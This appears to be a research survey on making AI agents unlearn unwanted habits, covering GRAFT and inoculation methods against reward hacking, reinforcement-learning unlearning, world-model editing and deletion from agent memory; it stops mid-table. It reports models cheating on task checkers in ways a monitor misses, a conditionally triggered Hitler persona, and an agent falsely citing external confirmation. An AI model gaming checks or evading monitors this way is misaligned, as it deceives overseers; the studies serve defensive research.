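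GRAFT also changes how the program compares attempts. Suppose the model tries a puzzle four times. It cheats in two attempts, which are flagged and earn a reward of 1 each. The two honest attempts earn 1 and 0. The usual method subtracts the group's average reward, 0.75, which gives the honest attempts +0.25 and −0.75. Only these two can change the retain adapter, so on balance the training would discourage what that adapter does. GRAFT instead subtracts the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, so the honest attempts get +0.5 and −0.5.

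### Results on puzzles and programming tasks

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles from Countdown-Code. The model submits both its answer and the program that checks it, so it can cheat in several ways. The monitor detected only one of these.

| Training | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Faulty reward, no monitor | More than half |
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26%, all of it undetected |
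| GRAFT without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating in the penalised model and might have released it.

Adding and deleting neurons was not enough by itself in "GRAFT without routing", which updated both adapters on every attempt and deleted one at the end. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Training on the anchor tasks alone improved this score only slightly, so most of the gain came from training on the puzzles, despite the faulty reward.

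The researchers also tested a version of GRAFT without reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating attempts. When given 99 new tasks and a prompt to look for ways to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated on none of them. Qwen3-32B without this training cheated on roughly 30%, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A model trained using GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%.

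Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Finding no cases in 99 tasks is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the prompt to cheat, the advantage largely disappeared. Most methods then led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

Ward and colleagues point out that refusing an instruction to cheat is not always desirable, because a developer may want a model to look for weaknesses in a test. They treat the result only as evidence that the method can reduce a tendency.

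### Why would undetected cheating disappear too?

GRAFT updates both adapters on undetected cheating, which earns a high reward, so the retain adapter could have learned to cheat. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations for why it mostly didn't.

One possible explanation is that detected cheating prevents exploration. A model that already earns full reward by cheating in a way the monitor flags gains little from finding another way to cheat. This fits the puzzle experiment, where the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. It can't explain the results with Qwen3-32B, which learned from a fixed set of attempts that included plenty of unlabelled cheating. It also doesn't explain several smaller experiments in which the model kept producing undetected cheating throughout training.

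Another possibility is inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes cheating likely, training has little reason to make it more likely still. Suppose the model's score for cheating is r + f, where r comes from the retain adapter and f from the forget adapter, and

p(cheating) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r + f))).

As before, a rewarded attempt raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. When r and f are both 0, p is 0.5 and the push on r is 0.5. If flagged attempts have already raised f to 4, the push on r is only 0.018, about 1/28 as large. Deleting the forget adapter then removes f and leaves r, which has barely grown.

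This works only if learning from detected cheating also makes undetected cheating more likely, and there is some evidence that it can. On a separate set of programming problems, the puzzle-trained model cheated in about 40% of attempts before deletion, mostly in a way that the puzzles did not allow. After deletion, it cheated in about 10%, close to the starting model's 11.5%. But when the researchers changed the prompts further, the extra cheating appeared in only one of five versions.

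Absorption would add to this effect by sending a larger share of each update to the forget adapter. It can't happen in the formula above, because r and f always receive the same push. LoRA adapters, which adjust existing weights instead of adding neurons, have a similar problem. Two of them on the same weights receive similar updates, and Ward and colleagues found that they separated the behaviours less well. GRAFT's adapters have their own neurons and can specialise. But in exploratory tests, update sizes did not separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had reported, so the evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak.

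### Where GRAFT fails

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, in six simple environments. In one, the model received a reward for correct answers and a bonus for certain filler words, but the monitor could detect only some of those words. GRAFT led to less cheating, on average across the six environments, than any other method they tried. It often did so even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could normally detect. But these runs used a penalty during the anchor updates, so they don't show what routing achieves alone.

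The same experiments exposed several ways to fail.

- **No honest attempts:** In a harder version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every prompt. Training then had no correct answers to reinforce, and GRAFT could not help. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting more worthwhile.
- **Lessons that don't carry over:** In an arithmetic task, the researchers swapped the forms of cheating that the monitor could and couldn't detect. The model trained with GRAFT then cheated about 60% of the time.
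- **Skills in the wrong adapter:** Honest attempts also update the forget adapter, so deleting it can remove something useful. In four of the five altered programming prompts, deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.
- **No anchor updates:** Without them, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments, although it hardly changed in the number puzzles.

The researchers deliberately chose environments where penalties lead to undetected cheating, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rules as monitors. A language model monitor would have less predictable blind spots, and the agent might learn to influence its judgement.

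### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation can also work without a special part of the network. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When they left this instruction out after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

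The researchers think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In one test, they first taught another model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt, though a similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters worked less well.

The method can also stop a model from learning a bad heuristic. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. When they included an instruction that described the false link during training, the model kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost to the misleading data.

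In another experiment, they trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. It had apparently learned to write working code from these examples without learning to cheat.

The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well to prevent sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but only if they already know which behaviour to look for and how to measure it.

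A more serious problem is that the model may learn to show the behaviour only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Adolf Hitler when a prompt contained a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the persona back.

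Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced this problem. The model was trained on false answers to trivia questions with an inoculation prompt. When given the same prompt again, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. A repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement.

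### Inducing the behaviour without a prompt

Preventative steering uses a vector in the model's activations instead of a prompt. The developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and stops adding it afterwards. This is the opposite of using a vector to suppress a trait in a finished model.

Inoculation adapters use a small trained add-on instead. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe three steps.

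1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter serves the same purpose as GRAFT's forget adapter, but it finishes learning before the main training starts. Random weights of the same overall size gave no protection, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave much less. The examples for step 1 did not have to resemble the main training data.

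An adapter can produce behavior that the model can't or won't produce when prompted. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher, hoping that it would learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the model use the cipher before training. Adapters largely prevented the model from learning the cipher while still letting it learn some French. Prompts also worked poorly in two other cases, where the unwanted traits were hate speech and sycophancy. Adapters reduced both traits, and preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases.

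| Method | What supplies the behaviour in training | What developers need beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction | A prompt that draws out the behaviour | Related prompts may bring it back |
| Preventative steering | A direction added to the activations | A vector for the behaviour | Less reliable than adapters for traits that are hard to prompt |
| Inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter | Examples of the behaviour alone | May weaken the wanted trait |
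| GRAFT | An adapter that learns during the main training | A monitor that catches some cases | May lose useful skills or miss other forms |

Across nine set-ups, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions that adjusted the adapters' strength for each input kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The margins of error were too wide to establish how much better adapters are on average.

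In the three set-ups tested for new triggers of the kind Dubiński and colleagues found, the basic version produced none. An automated search for other triggers also found none, but Riché and colleagues describe this result as weak evidence.

In the puzzle experiment, GRAFT did better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering. But when only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting also needs no monitor during training, so it may be the better choice when the behaviour is well understood and easy to describe. GRAFT also did better than an inoculation adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment, but each method was again run only once.

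### Why these methods can't repair a finished agent

All these methods limit what new training adds, so they have to be in place before the agent learns the pattern. Deleting GRAFT's forget adapter can't remove a habit from the original weights, which stay frozen during training.

Before training, Qwen3-32B cheated on roughly 30% of tasks when told to, and after GRAFT it cheated on none. The weights behind the original cheating were unchanged, so the retain adapter must have been holding the behaviour back, which counts as suppression under the definition used here.

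An engineer who discovers a harmful habit late could return to a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared and repeat the training with one of these methods. For something learned in pretraining, that could mean starting almost from scratch. Shilov and colleagues mention a possible alternative, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training so that engineers can delete it.

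## How is a reinforcement learning agent made to forget?

An engineer who returns to an earlier copy of an agent has to decide which experience to leave out when training resumes. Removing bad pictures from an image classifier's training data leaves the other pictures unchanged, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so what it experiences early on affects the data it collects later. A robot that once found a coin behind a door will open more doors afterwards. Its records will include those attempts, and nobody knows what it would have recorded if it had never found the coin.

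Learned values cause a further problem. Many agents estimate how much future reward each action will bring, using the rule

value of an action = reward + γ × value of the best action in the next situation,

where γ is again the weight given to later rewards. Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C, finds a reward of 10 in C, and γ is 0.9. Walking on is then worth 10 in C, 9 in B and 8.1 in A. Room A also has a side door worth 5, which the agent ignores. Deleting the record of the reward in C leaves the 9 and the 8.1 in place, so the agent still walks past the side door.

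### Forgetting a whole environment

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) stud­ies agents trained in many environments at once, such as 20 grid maps with different obstacles. The owner of one map might withdraw permission to use it, perhaps because it shows restricted sites. The researchers define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it.

Ye and colleagues rejected the usual standard of matching a retrained model, because an agent they retrained without one map did almost as well on that map as the original agent. The retrained agent had learned from the other maps to avoid obstacles and head for the target.

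Their first method, decremental reinforcement learning, has two steps.

1. The agent wanders through the environment at random and records what happens. Its trained policy would reach the target too quickly to collect enough data.
2. Training on these records minimises

loss = average of max |Q_new| in this environment + average of max |Q_new − Q_old| elsewhere,

where Q is the value of an action and max picks the largest number among the available actions. The first term is smallest when every action is worth 0, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer one over another. The second term keeps its values in the other environments where they were.

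The other method, environment poisoning, overwrites what the agent knows with incorrect knowledge. A program alters the environment, for instance by adding false obstacles, and the agent trains in the altered version. The program receives a reward for changing the agent's policy in that environment and keeping its performance high in others, and uses this reward to choose the next alteration.

On the grid maps, decremental learning raised the average number of steps to the target in the forgotten environment from 19 to 56. Results on the other maps hardly changed, though decremental learning disturbed a few slightly more than poisoning did. Each method took about 20 seconds, while retraining took 199. In a film recommender that treated each user as an environment, accuracy for the forgotten user fell from 92% to 69% with decremental learning and to 64% with poisoning. Accuracy for other users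 stayed at about 91%.

Ye and colleagues used environment inference to check what the agent still revealed about a map. A search program generates possible maps, keeps those that best explain the agent's movements, and combines and alters them over many rounds. It recovered about 50% of a five-by-five map before unlearning and 20% afterwards. But purposeful movement can reveal a map even if the agent never trained on it, because any agent that avoids obstacles shows where they are. The test therefore measures how sensibly the agent moves around a map as well as what it remembers of it.

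Making an agent fail on purpose can be dangerous. In a simulated aircraft landing, collisions with obstacles tripled after unlearning. An engineer removing a harmful habit usually needs the agent to act better in the situations that trigger it, so this definition of forgetting is much better suited to protecting privacy than to repairing an agent.

### Forgetting part of a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from existing records, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. Because the agent's actions don't affect the data, an engineer can say exactly which trajectories (recorded sequences of situations, actions and rewards) it should forget. But identifying those trajectories doesn't remove their effect on the values the agent has learned for other situations.

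TrajDeleter, the method that Gong, Li and colleagues, in *TRAJDELETER*, developed for such agents, has two phases.

1. In the forgetting phase, training lowers the value of the actions the agent chooses in the forget set and raises it in the retain set. It maximises

average value on the retain set − λ × average value on the forget set,

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. This phase lasts 8,000 training steps.

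2. In the convergence phase, another 2,000 steps bring the agent's value estimates on the retain set back towards those of the original agent.

During the forgetting phase, the agent's value function keeps learning from all the data, including the forget set. Its estimates guide the policy towards poor actions on the trajectories in that set. The agent can therefore appear to have forgotten a trajectory while still using information from it.

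To test for forgetting, the researchers briefly trained five copies of the original agent on the full data. They compared the values that the copies and the altered agent assigned to each trajectory, and counted a trajectory as forgotten if the altered agent's values were clearly outside the copies' range. In trials on agents whose training data they knew, the test identified about 80% of the trajectories an agent had learned from and rarely flagged one the agent had not seen.

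The main experiments used six training algorithms, forget sets of 1% or 5% of the data, and three simulated robots that learn to move forward. The table gives the average share of the forget set that the test still detected.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 199–223 minutes |
| Further training without the forget set | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.1% | 3–4 minutes |
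| Further training with random rewards on the forget set | 51.6% | 27.7% | 33.2% | 3–4 minutes |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 3–4 minutes |

The robots moved roughly as well after TrajDeleter as after retraining, with average scores within about 2%. The convergence phase mattered most for Hopper, whose score of roughly 3,400 dropped by nearly 1,300 points without it. Leaving out this phase hardly changed how much the agents forgot.

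Most of the failures came from one training algorithm, PLAS-P. For agents trained with it, the test still detected 41% to 61% of the forget set on Hopper and Walker2D. Gong and colleagues suggest that the test may be inaccurate for this algorithm because it often misses trajectories the agent has learned. But missing trajectories would make the figures too low, so it can't explain why they are high.

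In many other cases, the test detected less of the forget set after TrajDeleter than after retraining. On Hopper with the algorithm TD3PlusBC, for example, it detected 7% to 10% of the set in retrained agents and none after TrajDeleter. The test checks whether an agent differs from agents that remember the data, not whether it resembles one that never saw the data. An agent trained to give the forgotten trajectories unusually low values will also differ from agents that remember them.

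### Removing the effect of one observation

*Selective Amnesia* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) aims to match a retrained agent by removing the influence of one part of what the agent observes, such as a faulty sensor's reading. The method works on agents that store the value of every action in a table.

Suppose the agent in the corridor expected 10 in room C when a lamp was on and 2 when it was off. The lamp is normally off, and the engineer wants the agent to forget it.

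1. The first step, called Q-Cover, replaces the value for the unusual reading with the value for the default one, so the 10 in room C becomes 2.
2. Backward substitution then follows the recorded path towards its start and recalculates each value. Walking on is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in B and 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 in A.
3. Backward optimisation applies the rule for the best action along the same paths. In A, the side door is worth 5, so the agent now takes it.

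Deleting the record in room C left the last two steps undone. The correction changes a choice two rooms away from the lamp.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the altered agent chose the same action as an agent trained from scratch without the forgotten observation. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key at the left end of a row of six positions and unlock a door at the right end. After it forgot its position, it always chose the same action as the agent trained from scratch. The two agents also always agreed on a three-by-three grid where the altered agent forgot whether it had collected a token.

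In CliffWalking, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, the researchers added a signal that recorded whether the agent had passed a certain point. After the agent forgot this signal, the agreement averaged 85.8% over ten agents. About one choice in seven differed, and the score doesn't show whether those choices were harmless or sent the agent off the cliff.

This method would suit a heuristic based on a single input, but the reported experiments all used small tables in which the input had its own entry. A Pong agent that receives only pixels has no entry for the opponent's paddle, and its network has no separate row for each situation.

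### Editing a world model

Some agents plan or practise using the predictions of a learned world model. If the model learns something false, the agent may prepare for events that won't happen. *ADE* (Analytical Dynamics Excision; He and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to remove such errors without gradient training.

They trained world models of the same three robots on data with one of two kinds of fault. Some data contained a trigger, an extreme sensor reading that led the model to predict a reversed movement or a false reward of about 100. Other data came from outdated physics, with a tenth of the robot's normal friction or twice its normal mass.

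World models usually have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, so a corrupted step also affects later predictions. Removing only the corrupted steps from the data would leave those effects in place. The forget set for ADE therefore also includes every step after a corrupted one until the episode ends or the memory resets.

ADE also needs statistics on the data to be kept, but not the data itself. During the original training, a program saves running totals of each editable layer's activations and of their products. It then subtracts the forget set's totals to get those of the retain set. If 1,000 activations add up to 3,000 and the 100 in the forget set add up to 1,200, the other 900 add up to 1,800 and average 2.

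ADE uses these totals to calculate new weights for about a third of the network. He and Zhang tested ADE's three components on Hopper by leaving out one at a time.

| Component | Where it acts | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | Layers that take in observations and actions, and the first layer that reconstructs observations | Removes responses in directions that the retain set hardly uses, and damps others where the forget set varies unusually strongly | The movement trigger works in 100% of cases instead of 0% |
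| Mode B | Layers that predict the next state and the reward | Moves predictions on the forget set towards those that fit the retain set | Error over 50 predicted steps rises by 63% to 80% |
| Mode C | Connections that carry the memory forward | Damps up to three directions in which the forget set varies unusually strongly | Triggers stay removed, but the model predicts the old and new mass about equally well |

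Mode A resembles the projection used to remove a direction from activations, and the output falls back to its usual average. Mode A can do little to correct outdated physics, because a heavier robot moves in many of the same ways as a normal one. Modes B and C make most of that correction. After each group of edits, ADE runs the forget set through the altered model again so that the next edit fits the model's current memory.

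The next table compares methods on the reward trigger in Hopper. The planning score measures how well the model ranks possible plans, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It was 0.27 before unlearning and 0.65 for a model trained only on clean data. The times are averages over all three robots.

| Method | False reward left (originally +97) | Planning score | Seconds, triggers | Seconds, outdated physics |
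|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data, five passes | −0.2 | 0.18 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, one pass | +0.3 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gradient ascent | +86.9 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| NPO | +6.3 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Null-space projection | −0.1 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| ADE | 0.0 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

Gradient ascent left the trigger almost intact. Settings strong enough to remove it would have ruined the model's longer predictions, so tuning selected weak ones. Fine-tuning removed the false reward but made planning worse. Null-space projection, which also calculates its edits directly but doesn't rerun the data between them, was the fastest method. Its planning score was third here, just behind Selective Synaptic Dampening's 0.43, though the scores varied widely across the three training runs.

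ADE took 4.0 seconds on average across all tasks, compared with 17.8 seconds for five passes of fine-tuning. Gradient ascent (2.6 seconds) and a single pass of fine-tuning (3.8 seconds) were faster. These times don't include saving the totals during the original training. But ADE used the same settings for every task, while the seven competing methods needed a search over 63 settings for each task.

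ADE's results on outdated physics were less consistent. With altered friction, NPO made the model favour normal physics more strongly than ADE did on two of the three robots. In a single training run on a newer world model, DreamerV3, ADE again removed the triggers but left the 50-step error for the altered mass unchanged.

He and Zhang also checked whether the old physics remained in the model's memory. They gave the model pairs of histories, one from a normal Hopper and one from the heavier robot, followed by the same observation and future actions. Before unlearning, the heavier robot's history shifted later predictions towards the old physics. ADE reduced this shift by 66%.

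Even a perfect correction of the world model wouldn't correct a policy that had already learned from the model's errors. To measure performance, He and Zhang trained new policies inside the edited models, starting from a policy that imitated clean data. They did not test whether an existing policy would lose its habits.

### Resetting part of the agent

Unlike all the methods above, a reset doesn't require anyone to specify what the agent should forget. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to rely too much on early experience and ignore useful later evidence. They attribute this to training on a growing collection of data. For example, if an agent gathers ten batches and trains once on all its data after each one, it trains on the first batch ten times and the last batch once.

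Nikishin and colleagues reset part of the agent at regular intervals and let it learn again. If the agent in the example kept all ten batches, the reset part could learn from them equally. They report consistent improvements in Atari games and simulated robot control.

A reset can remove a habit that nobody has noticed, but only if the habit depends on the order or amount of early training. If the reward and the data still favour the habit, the agent is likely to learn it again. For example, a Pong agent that is reset and then trained further on the ordinary game could return to following its opponent's paddle. The reset part of the agent also loses useful skills, so the method is better suited to agents still in training than to finished ones.

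Later work made resets more selective. BIRD, a 2023 method that Ye and colleagues describe briefly, looks for planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents, then resets the weights of a limited number of highly ranked neurons to erase the shortcuts the backdoors use. This leaves more of the network unchanged than a general reset does, but the engineer again has to find the pattern first.

### Does a habit disappear with the environment that taught it?

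Suppose an agent trains in 20 mazes. In one of them the exit is always on the right, so the agent learns to turn right at every junction and then does the same in the other 19. If an engineer used decremental learning to make it forget that maze, the first term of the loss would make it wander there, and the second would keep its values in the other mazes unchanged. If those values favoured turning right, the agent would lose the habit in the maze where it learned it but keep it in the other 19.

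The results of Ye and colleagues are consistent with this. After unlearning, their agents did about as well as before in five environments they had never seen, which the researchers take as a sign that their methods erase the features of a single environment and keep the general rules. That suits an owner concerned about privacy, but a harmful heuristic can also be a general rule, and these methods might keep it. Retraining without the environment wouldn't necessarily remove it either, since the other environments may teach the same heuristic.

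Gong and colleagues got a more hopeful result in a poisoning experiment. They altered the recorded actions in 1% or 5% of the trajectories, which lowered the agents' average scores by 37% on Hopper, 7% on Half-Cheetah and 19% on Walker2D. After they applied TrajDeleter, the average scores were within 2% of those of agents trained on clean data. The scores were measured with the robots moving freely in the simulator, so the repair affected more than the listed trajectories.

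However, the researchers knew which trajectories were poisoned, and the retain set contained many examples of better behaviour. They also didn't compare TrajDeleter with ordinary further training on the clean trajectories in this experiment, so the recovery may have come more from the good examples than from the forgetting.

Removing an observation comes closer to removing a general heuristic, because the correction applies wherever the agent's choices depended on that observation. But it would not help with the right-turn habit, since the agent needs to see the junctions to find its way.

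None of these studies taught an agent a recognisable habit in one environment and then looked for it in others. They measured scores, steps, collisions, recovered maps, value estimates and matching actions. Researchers could test directly whether forgetting removes such a habit by training one agent on all 20 mazes and another on the 19 that don't reward turning right. If the first agent turned right more often in new mazes, they would make it forget the maze that rewarded turning right and test it again. The habit would count as removed if the two agents then turned right equally often in new mazes and found the exits equally well.

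## What if the pattern is stored outside the weights?

A language-model agent stores some of what it learns as text outside its weights. Between steps and sessions, the program that runs the model saves text such as notes about the user, summaries of long conversations, plans, and instructions for tasks the agent has done before (often called skills). It may also fetch documents and tool results. All this text goes into the prompt, so a rule of thumb in a note can guide the agent just as one in the weights can. Retraining the model leaves the note in place, and some patterns exist only in such notes.

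To find out where a habit is stored, an engineer can run the same model with an empty memory and no tools. If the habit disappears, the weights alone don't produce it.

### A withdrawn preference

Suppose a user tells an agent never to book with a certain provider. The program stores the message, and the agent later mentions the preference in a summary of the conversation. The user then changes their mind, and the program deletes the stored message. But the summary is still in the prompt when the agent makes its next booking, so the agent avoids the provider again.

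Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. In 30 episodes, each run with the options in both orders, the agent chose between two nearly equivalent providers. The withdrawn preference had ruled out one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the program deleted the stored record, an agent that had seen the preference avoided the provider every time. The agent never stated the preference, so a search for matching words would have found nothing wrong.

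The researchers also measured leaks of withdrawn facts, such as a home address, in 280 episodes from three sets of agent tasks. A fact leaked if it appeared in the final answer, a tool call or a new memory. The table shows the range across the three sets, and the last column shows how many tokens each method had to reprocess.

| Method | Episodes with a leak | Excluded provider avoided | Tokens recomputed |
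|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 36 |
| Delete the stored record | 86–100% | 100% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 55 |
| Remove the original text from the session, keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 80% | 200 |
| Remove the original text and everything derived from it | 0% | Not reported | 36 |
| Strike out matching words and rebuild the session | 0% | 100% | 220 |
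| Selective replay | 0% | 32% | 133 |
| Rerun the whole session without the fact | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |

Telling the agent to forget only suppressed the fact. In every episode of a smaller test, at least one of six differently worded questions got the agent to reveal it. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget was often enough.

Deleting matching words stopped all the leaks but did not change the agent's choice of provider. When the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words, the agent avoided that provider only 35% of the time, close to the normal rate. Removing only the original text left the rate at 80%, because the summary remained. Deleting words therefore works only if the engineer knows which words to look for and removes them everywhere they appear.

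Removing everything derived from the fact also stopped the leaks, but it left the agent without a summary or a plan. An agent that had never seen the fact would still have written both, and without them the altered agent used its tools differently.

### Replaying the session

Selective replay fills those gaps by having the agent write the summaries and plans again.

1. While the agent works, the program records where each item came from, for example that a plan drew on a summary and the summary on a message.
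2. When someone asks it to forget an item, the program uses these records to find the step at which the item entered.
3. It restores the agent's state from just before that step.
4. It repeats the later steps without the item, keeping all other inputs the same. Tools that would change something in the outside world run only as a simulation.

If a session has T steps and the item entered at step τ, selective replay takes T − τ + 1 steps. In a 20-step session where the item entered at step 15, that is 6 steps instead of 20. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always use fewer steps, because every step from τ onward may depend on the item. When they fixed the random choices, selective replay produced the same text as a complete rerun in all 450 comparisons.

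The replay also has to cover the cache, where the program stores the network's calculations for text it has already processed. When the researchers deleted only the calculations for the unwanted words, the fact still leaked in 13% to 93% of episodes, depending on the task set, because the calculations for later words had already used the deleted ones.

Selective replay recomputed about a ninth as many tokens as a complete rerun, but ordinary caching accounts for most of that saving. A rerun that reused cached calculations recomputed 202 tokens, compared with 133 for selective replay. The remaining advantage depends on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the item. Half of the later steps in these sessions were unrelated, and if all of them had depended on the item, there would have been no advantage over caching.

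The method assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way. A user who had never stated the preference might have asked different questions later, and a replay can't reconstruct those. It also can't cancel a booking the agent has already made.

### Tracing every copy

Replay and deletion both rely on a record of which stored items were derived from which. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a program doesn't use that record. They gave an agent a message containing a secret code, let the program build a summary, and then deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps without seeing the code. A single question recovered the code from the first agent in 68% of 200 cases, and from the second in none.

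In another test, the memory held the code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three different models still rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery dropped to zero when the program deleted or rebuilt everything derived from the original message. But the researchers had built the memory themselves and had a complete record of its contents, which a working system may not have.

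A summary can also lose a detail by chance. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted codes into 50 conversation histories and stored only summaries of the key facts alongside the originals. Questions recovered a code from the summaries in about 21% of cases. Deleting the original text did not change this rate, which was low only because the summaries had already left out many of the codes. Rewriting, deleting or redacting the summaries as well reduced recovery to zero.

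Deleting a fact is harder when an agent stores pictures, because a photo can reveal the fact without being linked to the message that stated it. In *MemLeak* (2026), deleting linked items reduced leakage from 48.7% to 12.0%. A second model then searched the remaining images for anything related to the deleted facts, which reduced leakage to 2.0%. However, it marked 21% of those images for removal, so a thorough search may also delete many harmless images.

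### When other records imply the same thing

Several records can together reveal a connection that none of them states. For example, a contract may name a firm, a public filing may name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking may name the owner's spouse. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets of this kind into long simulated conversations and tested five memory designs with four language models.

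The researchers first deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them. When a model was then given the remaining evidence directly, it worked out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. The agents' own memory search often missed some of this evidence, so an agent could fail to answer and appear to have forgotten the secret.

A language model then chose ten more messages to delete out of twenty candidates. The secret was still recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases, even though deleting five well-chosen messages would have prevented this in any of them. Much of the evidence was never among the candidates because it didn't resemble the request.

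The withdrawn preference could survive in the same way. The agent could infer it from a long run of bookings with the other provider, even if no note or summary mentioned it. Deleting those bookings would remove records the user probably wants to keep.

### Finding the answer again with tools

An agent can also use tools to recover information that is in neither its weights nor its memory. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen-3-4B forget facts about 100 famous people using NPO, which lowers the probability of chosen responses. They then gave the model search tools and databases. The score below, out of 100, measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response, so a lower score means more forgetting.

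| Model | No agent program | Agent with tools off | Agent with tools on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and a second stage of training | Not reported | 45.1 | 47.5 |

The middle column is a control. Running the model as an agent without tools hardly changed the score after NPO, so nearly all the recovery came from the tools. For example, when asked who wrote a collection of stories by H. P. Lovecraft, the model gave a wrong name without tools but named Lovecraft when it could use them.

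The second stage used reinforcement learning in simulated agent tasks. Another language model scored each complete attempt, giving +1 for a refusal or an uninformative answer, −0.5 for using tools to look for the forgotten fact, and −2 for revealing it. The training also rewarded ordinary tool use and correct answers about other subjects, so the agent wouldn't stop using tools.

This reduced recovery by 21 points, but the score for related facts that the agent should have kept also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. When the prompt required the agent to search before answering, the score for forgotten facts rose again to 59.6. Some of the apparent forgetting was just error. When asked about the same Lovecraft collection, the retrained agent named Ramsey Campbell as the author and wrote that "external knowledge" confirmed this.

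The facts were still in the databases, so the second stage had taught the agent not to look for them or repeat them. This training suppressed the facts by adding a new habit to the weights that controls what the agent does with outside information. The study tested facts, not heuristics. An agent that had unlearned a way of cheating might find it again in a saved skill or on a website, but that would need a separate test.

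### Testing memory and tools together

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on the invented authors from TOFU. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then added a memory, a local search tool, or both. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one, using 200 questions about forgotten authors and 3,800 about the others.

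| Added to the six unlearned models | Average score, forgotten authors | Average score, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.7 | 34.9 |
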